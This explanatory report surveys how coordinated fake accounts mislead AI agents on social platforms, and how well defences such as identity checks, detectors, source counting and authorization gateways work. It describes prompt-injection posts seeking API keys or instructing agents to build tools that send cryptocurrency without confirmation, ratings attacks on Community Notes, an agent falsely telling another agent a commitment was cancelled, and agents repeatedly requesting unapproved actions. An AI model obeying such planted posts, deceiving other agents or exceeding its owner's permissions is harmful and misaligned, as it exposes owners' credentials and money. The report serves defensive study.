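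R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer for three months. They report that X labels AI notes but judges them by the same ratings as human ones.

Community Notes doesn't simply count votes. It looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree, using a model of each rating:

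predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates all of these values from past ratings. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the last term accounts for their support and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. If raters with opposite viewpoints like it, the last term cannot account for both groups' support, so the estimate rises. X normally shows a note once the estimate passes 0.40.

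An account's viewpoint is only estimated from its earlier ratings, so an operator could have fake accounts rate other notes like members of opposing camps, then all approve the same one. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on X's published data. Fewer than ten added ratings lifted above the threshold up to 10.7% of notes that had below-median scores and at least ten ratings. The estimated cost was $30.50 per note, almost all of it for phone plans to verify ten accounts.

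The 10.7% figure assumes that the fake accounts can take up very extreme viewpoints. In the simulation, they reached only a narrower range, which lowers the figure to 7.0%. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, also left out X's other safeguards and the extra ratings a note attracts once it is public. They did not manipulate live notes, and X has since added a safeguard against the attack.

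Indicator found that a group of X users also coordinated on the real system, working together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts. Notes disappeared unusually often from 84 posts. X did not yet allow AI writers, so AI did not write these notes.

Coordinated raters could use false ratings to hide or promote a single note by an AI writer. They could also teach the writer which claims to make if a platform trained it on raters' comments, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes. The second risk is so far only theoretical.

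### The risks, by what the agent may do

The damage a misled agent can do depends on what its owner or platform lets it do.

| What the agent may do | On a live platform | In a test or simulation | Only argued so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a falsehood to followers | Observed | Shown | That followers come to believe it |
| Lend its endorsement | Observed | Shown | That followers trust the thing it endorsed |
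| Reveal private data or credentials | Addresses revealed, attempts to get credentials | Shown for prompt injection | Mass theft by coordinated accounts |
| Spend money | Attempts, no confirmed loss | Shown in simulated fraud | Theft from a deployed agent by coordinated accounts |
| Carry the error into other work | No documented case | Shown | Harm to an owner's real projects |

An agent that can post can repeat a false claim under its own name. Grok repeated extremist ideas from users to a large public audience. In Zenity's trial, other Moltbook accounts published their own versions of the planted posts, but Zenity gives only a few examples and cannot be certain that an agent chose to write them. Someone running fake accounts gains more by manipulating an agent with many followers, and the most by manipulating a platform's own chatbot, because its replies may carry the platform's authority.

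An agent that can like or follow can make a planted post more popular without writing anything. The planted post with 35 upvotes received 21 of them from accounts that Zenity did not control, and other operators' bots may have cast some of those 21. The agent's owner may also find that it has publicly backed a product or a politician.

**Revealing private data or credentials.** Even Zenity's harmless page revealed each visitor's IP address and approximate location. Some of the 3,378 malicious posts that 10a Labs found on Moltbook were attempts to get agents to hand over API keys, which let software use a service in the owner's name. Others advised agents to send their model traffic through a stranger's server, where the stranger could read every prompt and change the answers.

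None of these studies confirms that such a post worked. A researcher at the security company Tenable joined Moltbook undercover and saw prompt injection attempts, but no sign that attackers were compromising agents in large numbers. In earlier laboratory work, Zenity did use a prompt injection to take full control of a computer running OpenClaw, which would expose any credentials stored there.

The largest known exposure of credentials on Moltbook came from its open database rather than its feeds. Fortune (2026) reports that a single key in the site's code was enough to read and change almost everything. With that access, an operator could take over genuine accounts instead of creating fake ones.

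Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attempt to steal from agents on Moltbook. An account attracted agents with an emotional story, and its other posts contained hidden instructions to create a tool that could send cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. Zenity had not verified whether any money moved.

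The evidence that fraud succeeds comes from simulations such as the study by Ren and colleagues, in which agents playing people sent money to fraudsters. The agents in the heartbeat experiment recommended flawed financial services to their owners but could not buy anything. An agent with a wallet and no spending limit could both choose a flawed service and send it money, and blockchain payments are usually irreversible.

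An agent can do harm even if it never posts and has no access to money, because it can carry false claims into other work. In the heartbeat experiment, agents used claims from a social feed to choose software and cite research. Agents that went straight to the planted post and received the most explicit request to save recommended the vulnerable software in 80% of later sessions. The packages were real and the warnings were public, yet the rate was still 60% when the agents could search the web. When one post in 20 was planted, the rate was 13.3%, or about two runs in 15, with or without web search.

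No one has reported this happening to a real owner, but such a case would be hard to recognise. The owner would see a bad software recommendation, with nothing to connect it to the social network where it began. The agent's memory file might contain the claim without its source, and the fake accounts might already be gone. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no cases have occurred.

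## Protections and how well they have worked in tests

To influence an agent, posts from fake accounts have to get past the platform, the agent's judgement and the software that controls its memory and tools. If they do, people can still try to correct the damage. Researchers have tested protections at several of these stages, but mostly without fake accounts or a live feed. The results are better evidence of how the protections work than of how many attacks each one would stop.

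### Registration and identity checks

Limits on registration make each account more expensive. The phone plans for ten accounts in the simulated attack on Community Notes cost about $30, while ten ready-made X accounts cost about 13 euro cents at the NATO centre's reported price. A phone check that sellers could not get around would make accounts roughly 200 times as expensive. An operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would pay about $30,000 instead of €130, but one who only wanted to fill a single thread could easily afford ten.

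An identity check also has to establish that different accounts have different owners. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes software to manage an agent's dealings with other agents. The software's lowest layer signs every outgoing message, so a recipient can verify which agent sent it and which known person or organisation that agent serves. The paper does not test this design.

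Signatures would stop an operator from posting under somebody else's name, which Moltbook's open database allowed, but not from signing up under ten names of their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent could register several times with the identity system itself. It could also take over other agents, whose genuine identities would pass any check.

### Detecting accounts that act together

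After accounts are created, a platform can look for groups that behave more alike than chance would explain. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes the usual method, which links accounts that share content, use the same hashtags or act at nearly the same time. Operators can easily avoid these surface signals by using language models to give every account its own wording. The paper also cites the BotSim simulation, in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate against bots run by language models.

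Agents create a further problem, because honest ones can also act in step. One of the four signals that Zhang and colleagues used to find puppet clusters on Moltbook compared the ten-minute periods in which two agents were active:

overlap = periods when both were active / periods when at least one was active

A pair counted as correlated if its overlap was above 0.5. Two unrelated agents with 30-minute heartbeats have a one in three chance of their heartbeats falling in the same ten-minute period. If they do, and both agents post every time, their overlap is 1. If each agent instead posts at a given heartbeat with probability p, the overlap is about p/(2 − p), which is above 0.5 only if p is above two thirds. The signal would therefore flag honest agents that post regularly and miss an operator whose accounts skip half their heartbeats at random.

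Honest agents may also make similar choices. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that interacting agents can develop shared conventions and biases without anyone planning it. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, posts from accounts using the same model were much more alike when the accounts also shared a goal, so a detector might confuse a campaign with a hundred honest agents whose owners gave them the same job.

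Wrongly flagging honest accounts matters most when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It then flags 99 honest accounts, more than the 90 fake ones.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that detectors often seem more accurate than they are because researchers pick the honest accounts in a test at random. Most accounts post rarely, so they are easy to tell from busy bots. The paper recommends testing on honest accounts that post as often as bots do. Mukherjee and colleagues add that tests should use data from later periods and unfamiliar communities, because a detector may otherwise score well by recognising particular accounts or topics.

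Neither of the two Moltbook studies gives a false-positive rate, the share of honest accounts that a detector wrongly flags. MoltGraph supplies data for building detectors but does not test one. It labels accounts as suspicious if they repeatedly joined bursts of activity around posts that Moltbook had marked as spam. Nobody checked these labels by hand or confirmed that the remaining accounts were honest, so the data cannot provide a reliable false-positive rate.

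Coordination may often be harmless. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded the maintenance and testing accounts linked to Moltbook's creator, the number of coordinated posts in their comparison fell by 57%. A detector that flagged those accounts as run by one person would be correct, but banning them for manipulation would be a mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a warning sign and having a person review the evidence.

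### Counting sources instead of accounts

An agent can defend itself against apparent agreement by asking where each account got its information. Suppose five accounts recommend a plug-in and all cite the same post about a successful security test. These are five reports of one test, so the agent should become no more confident than if one account had cited the post.

For this reason, Boots recorded publishers, reports and original sources separately. But as described earlier, his agents often marked an unsupported claim as verified even when they could see that every report of it came from one source.

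Boots also tested showing agents a record of which earlier reports a report had relied on. This did not change how often they verified unsupported claims or requested unapproved actions. The test was weak because only 12 of the 30 workflows contained a suitable report, and agents in those 12 failed so often that a partial improvement might not have shown up in the combined measure. A program could count the original sources before the model reads the posts, but the study did not test this.

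Counting sources also depends on the accounts revealing where their claims came from. An operator can have each of the five accounts invent its own security test, and the agent will then count five sources. Even honest accounts often repeat something without saying where they read it.

### Outside checks and warnings

An agent can check a claim outside the feed without knowing who posted it. In the heartbeat experiment, however, web search gave agents only limited protection against recommending vulnerable software.

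Agents can also recognise that a claim is unverified and act on it anyway. Chugh and colleagues had agents schedule meetings for a professor and a student, and one agent falsely told the other that an existing commitment had been cancelled. With GPT-5.4 on both sides, the deception worked in every run. When one of the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, it worked in only 20–30% of runs, but the researchers had refined the attack using GPT-5.4, and adapting it to Claude might have raised the success rate. Some agents changed the calendar even after recognising that nobody had confirmed the cancellation. In one run where the attack failed, the professor's agent demanded verification and offered another time.

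Warnings are another option, but there is little evidence that they work. The agents in *Believed but Not Said* received no warning, and the paper leaves open whether telling them to correct false claims early would have protected the group. Such a warning would have to work quickly, since about 80% of the eventual false answers were present by the fourth of 16 rounds. Boots tried one notice about the quality of the evidence and another about checking approval. Neither changed the outcome, though these tests had the same weaknesses as the test with the record of sources.

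In the heartbeat experiment, the skeptical agent was misled far less often than the bold one. A standing instruction to doubt posts might therefore help, but it might also make an agent reject more true claims.

An owner could also filter messages before the agent acts on them. Chugh and colleagues propose a "personal firewall", a separate model context that would check each message against the owner's rules, the sender's authority and the agreed purpose of the conversation. They have not tested it, but another of their experiments shows a likely weakness. Five students' agents each asked the professor's agent about a different weekday, so that an adversary could combine the replies into a calendar for the whole week. In every run, the professor's agent gave its availability and named the events on its calendar. No single request looked improper, so a filter that judged them one at a time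 could have let them all through. Posts in a coordinated campaign can also look harmless individually, so such a filter could miss them too.

### Separate memory and cleared dialogue

If an agent accepts a planted post as true, its software can still limit how far the claim spreads. The software can keep the session in which the agent reads the feed separate from the owner's conversation, and require a separate check before the agent saves anything. In the heartbeat experiment, agents that had saved nothing never made the planted mistake in a new session.

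Separating an agent's sessions can make it worse at its task, as Chugh and colleagues found in a related setting. A professor's agent had to arrange one meeting with seven teaching assistants, handling each conversation in its own session or all of them in a single shared one. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, it succeeded in none of ten runs with separate sessions, because it could not combine the replies, and in nine of ten with a shared session. In other runs with shared sessions, the agent sent students updates about meetings that did not concern them. An agent that reads its feed in isolation would similarly struggle to connect a useful post with something its owner had said that morning.

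Boots's experiment did not show that clearing an agent's past dialogue to remove a false claim improves its decisions. Agents that kept their dialogue reached a correct, supported decision in 62 of 120 cases (51.7%), compared with 57 of 120 (47.5%) for agents whose dialogue was cleared. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so it does not show that clearing dialogue does harm either.

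Both groups of agents received the same current information, so clearing the dialogue removed the messages an agent had sent and received earlier, but not any false material in the current information. It may also have removed useful details about the task. Starting a new session is similarly unlikely to help a personal agent if the false claim is already in a memory file that loads at the start.

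### A gateway for consequential actions

An authorization gateway is a separate program between an agent and its tools. When the agent tries to send money or publish a document, the gateway checks its own record of permissions to see whether the owner has approved that action for that agent and whether it is within the approved limits. Because the gateway relies on this record, posting that the owner has agreed does not affect its decision.

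In Boots's experiment, the coordinating agents kept requesting unapproved actions. After a misleading campaign, they did so in all 90 cases under every correction method, and the gateway blocked every request. The simulated gateway was designed to block any request without a matching permission, so this result does not measure how well a real gateway would withstand programming errors or stolen credentials.

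In the test of cleared dialogue, every coordinating agent requested an unapproved action, even when its factual decision was correct. Reminding agents of the current permissions did not stop these requests. Some agents also made them in qualification runs with no attack, so an owner would need a gateway even on a feed without fake accounts.

A gateway cannot check whether the agent has a good reason for a permitted action. If the owner has allowed purchases of up to €50, the agent can still spend €40 on a bad product that fake accounts recommended. It also has no effect on false advice that the agent gives its owner, unless the owner then asks the agent to act on it.

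### Correcting the reports that depended on a false source

The simulation by He and colleagues showed that removing fake accounts does not remove all of their influence. Corrections therefore have to reach the genuine agents that passed on the fake accounts' claims.

Boots tested two versions of such a correction. In each of 30 simulated offices, 12 agents running on Qwen3-4B prepared short briefs on an event or a resource after a misleading source had introduced a false claim. Every agent then received a correction notice and one chance to reconsider. One version named only the original source, while the other also named the later reports that had used it. Both included the same warning and the same extracts from the correct records.

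Some notices also included scope revalidation, which repeated the current permissions with an instruction to check each action against them. The table shows the share of decisions that remained invalid.

| What the notice named | Without scope revalidation | With scope revalidation |
|---|---|---|
| The original source | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| The source and the reports that depended on it | 8.1% | 10.6% |

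Without scope revalidation, naming the dependent reports reduced invalid decisions from 52 to 29 out of 360 and raised successful repairs from 16 to 36 out of 63 wrong reports. With scope revalidation, the improvement in decisions was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.059).

Every agent received a notice in both versions, so the improvement did not come from reaching more agents. The more successful notice was also longer and more specific to the reports in use, and Boots could not determine which feature helped. The study used only one small model, and the publishers in the study were genuine services, not fake accounts.

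Using this method on a social network would require a record of which posts relied on which. Boots's agents cited their sources in a form that software could follow, but an agent on a feed may repeat a claim from memory without a link. A platform could at least notify the agents it had shown the planted posts to, though it would miss agents that got the claim elsewhere.

### Correction by other agents

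Agents can also correct one another in public. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happened on Moltbook. The researchers paired five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments written before language models became widespread. They then looked for challenges, meaning replies that disputed a comment or asked for its source.

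| Average across the five pairs | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that replied to another comment | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges that received any reply | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 1.2% | 40.9% |

A complete correction, in which the author returned and gave a substantive answer, followed only four of 1,005 challenges on Moltbook.

The keywords used to find challenges were less reliable on Moltbook. According to a model judge, only 22% of the comments that matched the keywords on Moltbook were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Adjusting for this narrows the gap in replies from about 33-fold to 11-fold.

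An inability to write corrections was not the agents' main obstacle. A separate test of 48,000 generated responses from four models varied whether an agent could see the challenge, whether it received a notification and whether it could take more than one turn. GPT-5.4 used correcting or clarifying language in 40.9% of cases when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it saw no text. The rate was 7.3% when it saw an unrelated comment of the same length, so the model was reacting to the disagreement. Notifications helped three of the models but slightly hurt the fourth.

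An owner could therefore tell an agent to read replies to its own posts at each heartbeat. This would help an honest agent correct a false claim it had repeated, but an operator's fake accounts would have no reason to retract anything. The study did not measure whether false claims lasted longer on Moltbook because authors failed to return. Even when an author posts a correction, its private answer may still be false, since agents in the ten-agent chat often hid false answers.

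Challenging a post can also help agents that only read the thread, as skeptical comments did in the heartbeat experiment. A platform might therefore do more good by showing dissenting replies prominently than by waiting for authors to correct themselves.

### The cost of ignoring other accounts

An agent could avoid most of these attacks by ignoring what other accounts appear to think, but then it would have little reason to read the feed. Its owner sent it there to find out what people recommend, what has stopped working or how people are reacting to a proposal.

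A more useful agent would allow for the chance that a thread is staged. Suppose each honest account supports a claim with a probability of 80% if it is true and 40% if it is false. Five independent supporters then multiply the odds by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one operator runs all five accounts and would support the claim either way. The odds should then rise by a factor of only about 3.6:

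(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8<sup>5</sup>) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 3.6

With 20 unanimous accounts, the factor falls to about 1.1, because 20 honest accounts would rarely all agree even about a true claim. Complete agreement in a long thread can therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among a few accounts. The calculation depends on how often threads are staged, which an agent cannot estimate well from the feed alone.

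How much an agent should distrust the feed also depends on the question. If the owner wants to know whether a software package is safe, the agent can take leads from the feed and check them against a security database. If the owner wants to know what other users think of the package, their opinions are the answer, and there may be nowhere else to check them. The agent then depends on the platform to establish that the users are different people.
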